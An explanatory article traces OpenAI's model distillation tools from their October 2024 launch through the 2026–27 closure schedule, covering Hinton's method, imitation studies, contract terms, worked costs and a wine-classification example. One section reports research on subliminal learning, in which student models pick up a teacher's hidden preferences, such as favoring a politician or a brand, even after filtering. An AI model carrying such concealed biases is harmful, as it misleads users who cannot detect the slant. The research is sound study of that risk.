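# OpenAI's Model Distillation Offering: From Its 2024 Launch to Its Withdrawal

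## Distillation and OpenAI's terms before October 2024

Model distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger, model, the teacher. Developers distill because large models are slow and expensive to run, and a small model that has learned one task from a large one can often do it for much less. On 1 October 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a set of tools for distillation, with OpenAI models as both teacher and student. The Stored Completions feature saved the teacher's answers, the Evals feature scored them, and OpenAI's existing training service produced the student. In 2026 the company began to close the parts the tools depended on. By then it had accused others, starting with the Chinese company DeepSeek, of distilling its models without permission.

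A contract clause accounts for most of the difference between the kind of distillation OpenAI sold and the kind it objected to. The clause is older than OpenAI's distillation product, and the technique is older than the clause.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Developers use OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API). The developer's software sends a request over the internet, the model runs on OpenAI's machines, and the API returns text called a completion. OpenAI bills by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Language models also write one token at a time. For each one, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text.

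Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. For a chat model, an example is usually a request paired with the answer the developer wants. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) until it is more likely to give answers of that kind. Fine-tuning is called distillation when the answers were written by another model rather than by people.

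Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana. They worked with classifiers, models that sort an image or a sound into one of a fixed number of classes, and noticed that the probabilities a good classifier gives to wrong answers hold information. For example, it is very unlikely to mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. The label "car" leaves this out, so Hinton and colleagues trained the student to reproduce the teacher's full list of probabilities.

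Let $v_i$ be the teacher's raw score, or logit, for class $i$, and $z_i$ the student's. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$p_i$ is the teacher's probability for class $i$, known as a soft target, and $q_i$ is the student's probability for the same class. The sums run over all classes $j$, and $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher $T$ flattens them. If the teacher's logits for the BMW are 5 for "car", 2 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot", the probabilities at $T = 1$ are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At $T = 4$ they are about 57%, 27% and 16%, so the ranking of the wrong answers has a real effect on training.

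The student minimizes a weighted sum of two terms:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Big) + \alpha\,\big(-\log q_c^{(1)}\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second is the usual training loss on correct labels, where $c$ is the correct class and $q_c^{(1)}$ is the probability the student gives it at temperature 1. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results by giving the correct labels considerably less weight than the soft targets. The factor $T^2$ is needed because the training signal from the soft targets shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, so changing the temperature would otherwise change the balance too.

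On a standard test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors. A smaller one, trained without the large one's safeguards against overfitting, made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected a single number, the network's bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to other digits.

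For a language model, the classes are the tokens of its vocabulary, so the classic method needs the teacher's probability for every token at every position in the text. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) point out in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that a company selling access through an API hides the model's architecture, training data and next-token probabilities. The customer has only text to train on, so for each token $y$ that the teacher wrote, the student can only minimize $-\log q_y$. This is the second term of Hinton's loss, with the teacher's token in place of the correct label.

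A completion's text omits the probabilities the teacher gave to words it didn't choose. If the teacher gave "daily" a probability of 55% and "weekly" 40%, and drew "daily", the student trains as though "daily" were the only right answer. Repeating the request would recover some of this information, since a 40% alternative turns up within a few tries. But an alternative with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in a million paid completions. Hinton and colleagues found that where the teacher is very confident, much of the useful information is in the ratios between probabilities of about that size.

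### Alpaca and the limits of imitation

Developers could still train a useful student on text alone. In March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), from a Stanford group, described a student that cost less than $600 to produce. The teacher was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and the student was LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta had released to researchers. The group started with 175 human-written instructions with answers and used them to prompt the teacher for more, until they had 52,000 distinct instructions with answers. This cost under $500 in API fees. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight rented processors and cost under $100.

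Five of the student authors then compared answers from the two models without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small and the judges had a stake in the result. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that it might be limited in scale and diversity. They also reported that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. For instance, it wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

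Results like this one led many people to think that anyone could copy a leading model cheaply. Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this by fine-tuning models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. They tried two kinds of imitation. For broad imitation, they gathered conversations that users had already posted online, including about 50,000 dialogues from the website ShareGPT. For narrow imitation, they chose one task, answering short factual questions like those in the Natural Questions benchmark, and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 examples from ten seed questions.

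Crowd workers liked the broad imitators. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, they rated about 70% of the answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the same models did no better than before their fine-tuning, and sometimes worse, and more imitation data did not help. The narrow imitators improved a great deal on their one task:

| Natural Questions score | 7B model | 13B model |
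|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 17 | 20 |
| After broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
| After narrow imitation | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | 31 |

The 13B model started 11 points behind ChatGPT. Training it on 6,000 examples raised its score by 7 points, while training it on the much larger broad dataset lowered its score by 5.

The crowd workers had mostly been judging style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. A second ChatGPT answer did so 83% of the time. The share of the model's answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, but their factual accuracy did not improve. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and that fine-tuning on perhaps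 a thousandth as much data cannot replace it. They thought closing the gap in general ability would take either a better base model or an imitation dataset closer to pre-training scale. They were not certain, because they had used only simple ways of collecting data and had not tried having the teacher model grade the student's own attempts.

Later work has tried something close to that. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token, so the student gets the information an API withholds. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) reports such an experiment with two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-32B as teacher and Qwen3-8B as student. Across three narrow training sets, the student reached 99.34% of the teacher's score on the kind of task it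 had trained on. On other tasks it scored 3.73% below its own starting point, although the teacher was generally better at those too. These figures confirm the Berkeley result on narrow training and make it more precise. They also suggest that the missing probabilities are only part of the problem with training on text. The experiment used only narrow data, so it doesn't show how much a student would improve with a very large and varied dataset.

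None of this is much of an obstacle for a business with one well-defined task, and such businesses were the natural customers for the distillation offering OpenAI released in 2024.

### What the contract allowed

Taori and colleagues barred all commercial use of Alpaca for three reasons, one of which was that OpenAI's terms prohibited the development of competing models. The wording of the time appears in the terms of use dated 14 March 2023, the day after the Alpaca announcement, which covered both the API and ChatGPT. OpenAI (2023) told customers that they may not "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The ban had no exceptions, so read literally, it applied even to a customer who fine-tuned one OpenAI model on the answers of another, if the result counted as a competitor.

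By the end of that summer, OpenAI had a separate contract for businesses and developers that added two exceptions to the ban. Under OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) of 28 August, a customer could use output to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the customer did not distribute them or sell them to third parties. A customer could also use output to "fine tune models provided as part of our Services". OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) of 14 November repeat the clause word for word.

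The second exception is the legal basis of the 2024 product. A small OpenAI model that has learned to answer like a large one is a substitute for it, at least on some tasks, so without the exception OpenAI would have been selling tools for something its own contract arguably forbade. Distillation is licensed if the teacher model's owner permits it by contract, and unauthorized if it breaks the owner's terms. For OpenAI's general-purpose models, the license covers students that OpenAI itself provides.

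All of these contracts also give the customer ownership of the output. In March 2023 OpenAI assigned its rights in the output to the customer, on condition that the customer kept to the terms. From August the business contract said that the customer owns all output, as far as the law permits. This ownership is compatible with the ban because the customer may publish or sell the output but has separately promised not to use it to build the kind of model the ban covers.

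In May 2025 a new Services Agreement kept the arrangement but changed some of the wording. OpenAI grouped the two exceptions under the name "Permitted Exception" and described the second as the right to "fine tune or customize models" provided through its fine-tuning service or other services on its pricing page. So the exception depends on OpenAI continuing to offer models to fine-tune. A separate clause, which first appeared in the August 2023 terms, forbids "model extraction or stealing attacks". The Permitted Exception does not apply to that clause, and the agreement does not define the phrase.

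The public version in force in late 2026 took effect on 1 January, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to such documents. It still bore that date when ConductAtlas last captured it on 21 October. The version that the US government's purchasing agency approved on 30 April 2026 kept the ban and both exceptions in the wording of May 2025, so the public version is unlikely to have a different rule. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a supplement updated on 13 November, add no rule about distillation.

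### Three students

For example, an online shop might have a large OpenAI model answer 5,000 customer emails about returns. Staff delete the bad answers, and the shop fine-tunes a smaller OpenAI model on the rest. The second exception covers this, whether or not the smaller model counts as a competing model.

A start-up might collect a million answers from the same large model on many subjects, fine-tune an open-weight model on them, and sell access to the result as a general assistant. The contract forbids this because the student model is not a classifier, is not provided by OpenAI, and competes directly with ChatGPT. That does not settle whether OpenAI could enforce the ban in court.

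The terms are harder to apply to a law firm that has an OpenAI model summarize 10,000 contracts, fine-tunes an open-weight model on the summaries, and runs that model on its own computers for its own lawyers. Summarizing is not obviously a way to "categorize, classify, or organize data", and the fine-tuned model is not an OpenAI model, so neither exception clearly applies. The answer then depends on whether the model competes with OpenAI's products and services, and the agreement's definitions don't include "compete". The firm can argue that it doesn't sell AI, and OpenAI can reply that the model replaces summaries the firm would otherwise have bought from OpenAI. The first exception gives OpenAI some support, because it protects classifiers only while they stay in-house, and it would hardly be necessary if in-house models never counted as competitors. But lawyers often write exceptions just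 to settle doubts. To be safe, the firm could fine-tune an OpenAI model instead, as long as OpenAI still offered fine-tuning.

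## How the October 2024 tools worked

Some developers were distilling OpenAI models before October 2024, but they had to assemble the process themselves. They saved the teacher's answers with their own code, turned them into a training file, sent it to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and wrote more code to measure whether the student had improved. If it hadn't, they repeated the steps.

OpenAI announced a replacement for this work on 1 October 2024 at DevDay, its developer conference in San Francisco. *Model Distillation in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) describes two new tools, Stored Completions and a beta version of Evals, that feed into OpenAI's existing fine-tuning service. In OpenAI's examples, the teacher was usually GPT-4o, its main general-purpose model at the time, and the student was GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

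### From first test to finished student

The process in the announcement starts with an evaluation. The developer collects test requests, writes criteria for a good answer, and scores the student before any training to get a baseline. John Allard and Steven Heidel of OpenAI demonstrated this at DevDay with Superhuman, an email app that suggests quick replies. The software developer Simon Willison described their session in *OpenAI DevDay 2024 live blog* (Willison, 2024). Their evaluation checked whether a reply addressed the right person, dealt with the most pressing issue, and made sense. In the run shown on screen, labeled "4o", the answers passed these tests 95%, 91% and 97% of the time.

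Next, the developer calls the teacher through the API as usual, but adds the setting `store: true`. OpenAI then keeps a copy of the request and the answer, without slowing the answer down. A company can therefore build its training set from requests its customers are making anyway. The developer can also label each request with metadata, such as "department: accounting", to make completions easier to find later.

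In OpenAI's dashboard, the developer filters the saved completions by model and label and clicks a "Distill" button. The platform makes a training file from the selection and opens a form for choosing the student model. OpenAI's guide, *Model distillation*, says training takes 15 minutes or longer. It suggests that a few hundred examples might be enough, though a more diverse set of thousands sometimes works better.

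The filtering was cruder than the announcement implied. Developers set the labels in the request, before the teacher model answered, so a label could record the topic but not the quality of the answer. In *Distillation*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported having no way to delete low-quality completions and no easy way to filter them out. OpenAI had told the user that it was working on a solution.

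After training, the developer runs the same evaluation on the student and compares the result with the teacher's. If the student falls short, the developer adds examples of the requests it handles badly, or changes the training settings, and trains again. In OpenAI's guide, developers store completions before evaluating. That order suits someone who has no test set yet, because Evals could use stored completions as test data.

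Allard and Heidel recommended distillation most strongly for narrow tasks that tolerate some errors. They said a larger and more varied dataset may be necessary for narrow tasks that need high precision, including many kinds of categorization, and for broad tasks where precision matters less. For broad tasks that need high precision, they advised staying with the large model. Their advice fits the Berkeley experiments of 2023, in which small models improved on one task but not in general.

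They also warned about rare cases. For example, if one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a sample of 1,000 payments has about a 37% chance of containing no fraud, and a student trained on such a sample would have no examples of the teacher flagging it.

### What OpenAI stored, and who could see it

Stored Completions kept the whole request, including anything the developer's customers had typed. The metadata in OpenAI's announcement code sample consists of a username, a user ID and a session ID, so a stored record could also identify the person behind the request.

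Accounts differ on how long the tool stored completions. Willison wrote during the keynote that it would keep them "permanently", and used the word again the next day, but OpenAI's guide lists a period of 30 days. The guide is better evidence of what developers got, since Willison was summarizing a talk as it happened, but OpenAI may also have changed the period after the launch. With a 30-day limit, a business that needed three months to gather enough examples would have to make training files along the way or keep its own copies.

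OpenAI advised customers with sensitive completions to consider storing them in a separate project with limited access, because colleagues could otherwise read them in the dashboard. According to its data rules as of November 2026, OpenAI has not trained its models on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opted in. By default, it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, whatever the `store` setting. Some customers have OpenAI's approval for "zero data retention", under which it keeps almost nothing. OpenAI treats `store` as false for these customers even when the request sets it to true, so they can't save completions for distillation in this way.

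### A teacher that hid its working

OpenAI named o1-preview, a reasoning model, as another possible teacher. Before answering, o1-preview wrote a reasoning trace, intermediate text in which it could try an approach, find a mistake and start over. OpenAI withheld the trace from users and returned only the final answer, which was enough for distillation because fine-tuning needs only a request and an answer. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, also listed o1-preview among the models whose completions customers could store.

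However, the student could not learn the teacher's reasoning. Suppose a warehouse asks o1-preview how to pack twelve items into as few boxes as possible. The model might try and reject several arrangements in its reasoning trace before it answers "two large boxes and one small". The training example contains the list of items and the answer, but not the rejected arrangements. From many such examples, GPT-4o mini might learn that an order of this size usually takes about three boxes, but it would not learn how to search for an arrangement that fits.

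The student also does much less computation. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, and the teacher may write thousands of tokens before answering, while the student answers immediately. This may not matter much for sorting support tickets, where the answer follows from patterns in the request. On problems with many dependent steps, the student would probably learn to match the form of the teacher's answers more reliably than it would learn to get them right. OpenAI's announcement includes no scores for a student trained on o1-preview's outputs.

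### The wine experiment

OpenAI published scores for a student model distilled from GPT-4o in *Leveraging model distillation to fine-tune a model* (2024), a notebook dated 16 October. It contains code and results for one task, guessing the grape variety of a French wine from a review. The data came from a public set of wine reviews on Kaggle, a website for data scientists. The notebook's code kept only the French wines and dropped every variety with fewer than five reviews, leaving 76 varieties and blends. It then drew 500 wines at random.

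The prompt gave the model each wine's winery, province, region and price, along with the reviewer's name, score and description. It then listed the 76 options and asked for the most likely one. A separate instruction described the model as an expert sommelier. A feature called Structured Outputs restricted the answer to the 76 names.

GPT-4o got 409 of the 500 wines right, and GPT-4o mini got 345. The author selected GPT-4o's stored answers in the dashboard and trained GPT-4o mini on them with the default settings. The two original models and the newly trained one then classified a new random sample of 300 French wines.

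| Model | First sample (500 wines) | Second sample (300 wines) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.80% | 79.67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.00% | 64.67% |
| Distilled GPT-4o mini | not tested | 79.33% |

On the second sample of 300 wines, distillation raised GPT-4o mini's score from 194 correct answers to 238, one fewer than GPT-4o's. The gain of 44 is too large to be luck, but each score has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the distilled model could be a few points better or worse than GPT-4o. GPT-4o and the original GPT-4o mini scored 2 and 4 points lower, respectively, on the second sample than on the first, although neither model had changed.

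The code draws the 300 test wines from all the French wines, including the 500 used for training, so some may appear in both. The effect is probably small. If there were 20,000 French wines, for example, about seven or eight of the 300 would be repeats.

More importantly, the author never trained GPT-4o mini on the correct grape varieties, although the dataset included them. The student learned from every GPT-4o answer, including the 91 wrong ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers for the same 500 wines might have done as well or better, so the experiment isn't evidence that a teacher is better than correct labels. It is more informative for a business that has plenty of requests but no correct answers, which is the usual reason to distill.

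The task was also easy to distill. The student model only had to pick a grape variety from a list, and the prompt included the wine's region, which often determines the grape. Chablis, for instance, is made from Chardonnay. The result is good evidence for similar classification tasks, but weak evidence of how well a distilled model would write emails.

### How much was new

The day after the launch, Willison called the distillation offering "more of a usability enhancement and minor rebranding" of OpenAI's existing fine-tuning features in *OpenAI DevDay* (Willison, 2024). He had been saving his own prompts and answers to a database for more than a year, which is most of what Stored Completions did. Allard and Heidel had acknowledged that many people already distilled models on OpenAI's platform, though it took a lot of work.

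The training method supports Willison's view. The announcement describes only training the student on the text of the teacher's answers, which developers could already do. OpenAI ran both models on its own machines, so it could in principle have trained the student on the teacher's token probabilities, as in Hinton's original method, without showing customers those probabilities.

Willison thought Evals mattered more than Stored Completions. In his view, the hard parts of fine-tuning are collecting good examples and building reliable tests. He had once fine-tuned GPT-3 to tag his blog posts, and the disappointing results put him off spending more money on it. He expected the two tools together to make fine-tuning much more manageable.

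Evals would have been more useful for some tasks than others. The wine notebook scores the models with a few lines of Python, because checking a grape variety takes one comparison. Judging whether an email reply makes sense is harder to automate, so a ready-made tool would have saved more work there.

Willison also saw a strategic reason for OpenAI to promote fine-tuning. Developers can often move a prompt written for GPT-4o to a competitor's model with few changes, but a fine-tuned model stays on OpenAI's platform, and its owner depends on OpenAI to keep running it. That dependence became a practical concern when OpenAI began closing the tools in 2026.

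### Traits that filtering can miss

Filtering the teacher's answers can remove only the faults that a person or program can recognize. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up its teacher's traits from data that looks unrelated to them. They gave a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and had it write unrelated text, such as sequences of numbers. They then filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. In the owl example, this copy was more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal than a copy trained on data from a teacher without the trait.

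*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's own fine-tuning API.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment and extended it to politicians. Each teacher generated 30,000 sequences, and the student trained on 10,000 that passed the filter. When both models were Qwen2.5-7B, a student whose teacher favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the comparison student. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Stricter filtering would probably not have helped, because a simple classifier trained to distinguish the numbers of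 a teacher that favored pandas from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance.

Skills can pass to a student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A student fine-tuned on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

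The strength of the effect depends on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged, but not when they updated all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that updating all the weights also produces the effect if there is far more data, and concludes that it is not only an artifact of LoRA. But with 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favored cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one with all its weights updated. OpenAI doesn't disclose which method its API uses.

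GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are different models, which lowers the risk considerably. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of the owl preference between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an instruction like "you love owls" shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and that training on the teacher's output shifts the student's activations in the same direction. On this account, a different model represents owls differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't make it prefer them.

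The protection isn't complete. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the number experiment on Pythia, a family of small open models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When one model had 160 million parameters and the other had 410 million, only 18% did, and their median gain was 1.9 points, although the largest was 44.8. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini probably resemble the second case, but OpenAI hasn't published how it built GPT-4o mini, so the two could be more closely related than their names suggest. A developer who trained GPT-4o mini on answers from another copy of GPT-4o mini would be in the first case.

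A business is more likely to pass on a model's hidden preference through ordinary text than through numbers. Feng and colleagues discuss an experiment called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions. A filter removed every answer that referred to the preference, yet students built on other models still acquired it. Later work attributed this to subtle hints in the wording, which people could often spot by reading the data. So if a shop instructs GPT-4o to favor its own brand and trains GPT-4o mini on the answers, some of that favoritism could carry over even after staff delete every answer that names the brand. The shop would have to test for favoritism separately, because an evaluation that scores only the task would not detect it.

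## What distilling cost and saved, and why the tools were withdrawn

Businesses accepted these risks mainly to save money. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024), released the same day as the distillation offering, lists the then-current prices in dollars per million tokens. The last column below shows the cost at those prices of a million requests, each with 800 input tokens and 200 output tokens, or about 600 words of question and 150 words of answer.

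| Model, October 2024 | Input | Output | One million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 | $4,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | $240 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o mini | $0.30 | $1.20 | $480 |

OpenAI charged separately for training. In April 2025, LLM Pricing Table, a price-tracking website, listed the training price for GPT-4o mini as $3 per million tokens, and CostBench's *All OpenAI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing* gives the same figure as a historical rate. Training GPT-4o cost $25 per million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT-4o* (2024).

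At launch, OpenAI stored completions for free and charged the normal token price for Evals. Until 31 October it also gave developers 2 million free training tokens a day on GPT-4o mini and 1 million on GPT-4o, continuing an offer from August. At the rates above, the free tokens were worth up to $6 and $25 a day. Until the end of the year, developers could run up to seven evaluations a week for free if they shared them with OpenAI, which would use them to improve and evaluate its future models.

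OpenAI offered free evaluations in exchange for customers sharing them, which gave it realistic tests that businesses had written for their own work. Free storage and training encouraged customers to build models that only OpenAI could run. The effect on OpenAI's revenue depended on which model the customer had been using. A customer who moved a million requests from GPT-4o to the student model paid OpenAI $3,520 less, while one who moved from the original GPT-4o mini paid twice as much as before.

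### When distilling paid for itself

A developer recovers the fixed cost of distilling after $N$ requests:

$$N = \frac{D + R + E}{c_T - c_S}$$

$D$ is the cost of the teacher's answers, $R$ the cost of training and $E$ the cost of evaluation. $c_T$ and $c_S$ are the costs of one request on the teacher and on the student. A request with 800 input tokens and 200 output tokens cost 0.4 cents on GPT-4o and 0.048 cents on the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a saving of 0.352 cents.

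If the developer trains on 1,000 such examples and the training passes over them three times, it uses 3 million tokens and costs $9. A business that stores answers it already buys for its customers has no other data cost, so it recovers the $9 after about 2,600 requests. Buying the 1,000 answers just for training would add $4 and raise the break-even point to about 3,700 requests. Testing the teacher, the untrained student and the trained student on 200 requests each would add about $1, and having GPT-4o grade the 600 answers might add another $2, which brings the break-even point to roughly 4,500 requests.

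With bought data and no evaluation, distilling breaks even after about 3.7 requests per training example, whether the training set has 500 examples or 50,000.

A more expensive teacher lowers this ratio. The reasoning model o1-preview cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and OpenAI billed its hidden reasoning trace as output. With a 2,000-token trace, each answer in the example would cost 14.4 cents, and a thousand would cost $144. Each later request would save nearly 14.4 cents, so about 1,070 requests would recover the full cost. This assumes that the student's answers are good enough to use, which is doubtful for problems that need 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

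These figures all leave out staff time, which could easily be the largest cost. If a developer who costs $800 a day spent two days collecting examples and testing the student, the break-even point would rise from 3,700 requests to about 460,000. A business with 1,000 requests a day would take 15 months to break even, and one with 100,000 a day would take less than a week.

### What else the money could buy

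The original GPT-4o mini was also an alternative to the fine-tuned student. It cost half as much and needed no training, so the student was worth buying only if it gave better answers. In the wine experiment, the student gave about 147 more correct answers per thousand. At the prices in the example, those would cost an extra 24 cents, so the student would be the better choice if a wrong answer cost the business more than about a sixth of a cent.

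Jesson, Bianconi and colleagues, in *Distillation with Programmatic Data Curation*, measured savings on a wider range of work. They fine-tuned six small models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on a large OpenAI model's successful answers, and compared them with GPT-4.1, a large model OpenAI released in April 2025. They calculated cost per success by dividing the cost of a task by the share of tasks the model completed correctly.

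By this measure, the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini was 19.1 times cheaper than GPT-4.1 at picking out names in text. It was 14.4 times cheaper both at navigating a simple text game and at searching Wikipedia for articles to check a claim. In simulated customer service, which involves using tools and following company rules, it was 8.7 times cheaper for a shop and 5.2 times cheaper for an airline. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was cheaper still on all five tasks, by factors of 10.4 to 31.

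There are two reasons to discount these numbers. Jesson and colleagues promote TensorZero, their own software for collecting answers and fine-tuning models. Their measure also counts only the wasted fee when a task fails. The student models were trained only on the shop's conversations, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini did worse than the original on the airline's. It still gets credit for a fivefold saving, although an airline would probably care more about the passengers the model failed to help.

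The reported savings factors also look too large given the models' prices. GPT-4.1's input tokens cost $2 per million, 6.7 times as much as those of a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. If the two models used similar numbers of tokens, a factor of 14.4 on the Wikipedia task would require the student to succeed more than twice as often as GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 36% of the training tasks, so the student would have needed about 78%. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini reached only 46.8%. The factor is more plausible at the price of the original GPT-4o mini. If Jesson and colleagues used that price, the true savings factors were about half as large, between 2.6 and 9.6, which is still substantial.

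Prompt caching, another feature OpenAI launched on 1 October, made GPT-4o itself cheaper. When a request began with the same text as a recent one, OpenAI charged half price for the repeated part. The discount applied only to prompts of more than 1,024 tokens, so the 800-token requests in the example did not qualify. OpenAI cleared its caches after five to ten minutes without use, which limited the benefit for a business with few requests.

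The caching discount was significant for long prompts. If the first 2,560 tokens of a 3,000-token prompt were always the same, caching cut the cost of a GPT-4o request with a 200-token answer from 0.95 cents to 0.63. OpenAI gave fine-tuned models the same discount, so the student's cost for that request fell to 0.076 cents, still 88% below GPT-4o's. Caching therefore left the percentage saved unchanged, but because each request saved less money, it took more requests to recover the cost of distilling.

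Developers can sometimes save more money by training a student model to follow instructions that they then leave out of the prompt. In *Did the model distillation feature disapper from openai platform?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that OpenAI's tool didn't give developers the control over content they needed to build a training set for this.

The most serious competition for distilled models came from OpenAI's newer models. Olivier Godement, OpenAI's head of product for the platform, told VentureBeat (2024) at the 2024 conference that the company had cut costs almost a thousandfold in two years. A distilled model doesn't benefit from such progress because it doesn't change after training.

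But prices didn't fall steadily. The table below shows what the same million requests would cost at the prices that ChangeRadar's *OpenAI*, a page on a price-tracking website, recorded in August 2026, and at those on OpenAI's own list in November.

| Model | Input | Output | One million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, August 2026 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, August 2026 | $0.75 | $4.50 | $1,500 |
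| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, November 2026 | $0.80 | $3.20 | $1,280 |
| GPT-6 Luna, November 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $180 |

In August, a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini at its 2024 price of $480 would still have cost less than a third as much as GPT-5.4 mini. But GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released on 22 September, is priced below even the original GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes it as a reasoning model, though, so it may write extra tokens before it answers. In the example, about 600 of these per request would make it as expensive as the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini.

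### How OpenAI closed the tools

The first sign of trouble came by May 2025, when forum users were reporting that they could no longer find the "Distill" button in OpenAI's dashboard. One still couldn't see it after turning on storage. OpenAI's list of closures doesn't include the button, so it's unclear whether OpenAI removed it on purpose.

The rest of the withdrawal is better documented. These are the dates in OpenAI's *Deprecations* and in a later version of the list from November 2026:

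| Date | What closes |
|---|---|
| 28 July 2025 | o1-preview |
| 7 May 2026 | New training by organizations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | New training by organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano |
| 31 October 2026 | Changes to existing evaluations in Evals |
| 30 November 2026 | Evals |
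| 6 January 2027 | New training by all remaining customers |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with their fine-tuned versions |

Evals may not have closed on time. On 1 December, the day after the closure was due, *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) still described it as scheduled. Gonzales warned that developers may not notice the loss, because a test that never runs can be harder to spot than one that fails. OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, an open-source tool that developers can run on their own computers. OpenAI calls Promptfoo more flexible, but developers who switch give up the single platform that OpenAI advertised in 2024.

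The list has no closing date for Stored Completions, so developers may still be able to save a teacher model's answers after January 2027. However, they will not be able to use the self-serve platform to train an OpenAI student model on those answers.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are the only models on OpenAI's November price list that customers can still train. The last day to train them is 6 January, and both shut down on 14 January, so a customer who trains one on the last day can use it for about a week.

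On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down these models in January, three months later. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less, and it gives no reason in the list for the shorter period. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity.

These dates apply only to OpenAI's own platform. Microsoft offered its own version of Stored Completions on Azure and sets its own retirement dates for the models and tools it sells there, so OpenAI's notices don't show whether the Azure version is still running or how long it will last.

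### OpenAI's reasons and its customers' objections

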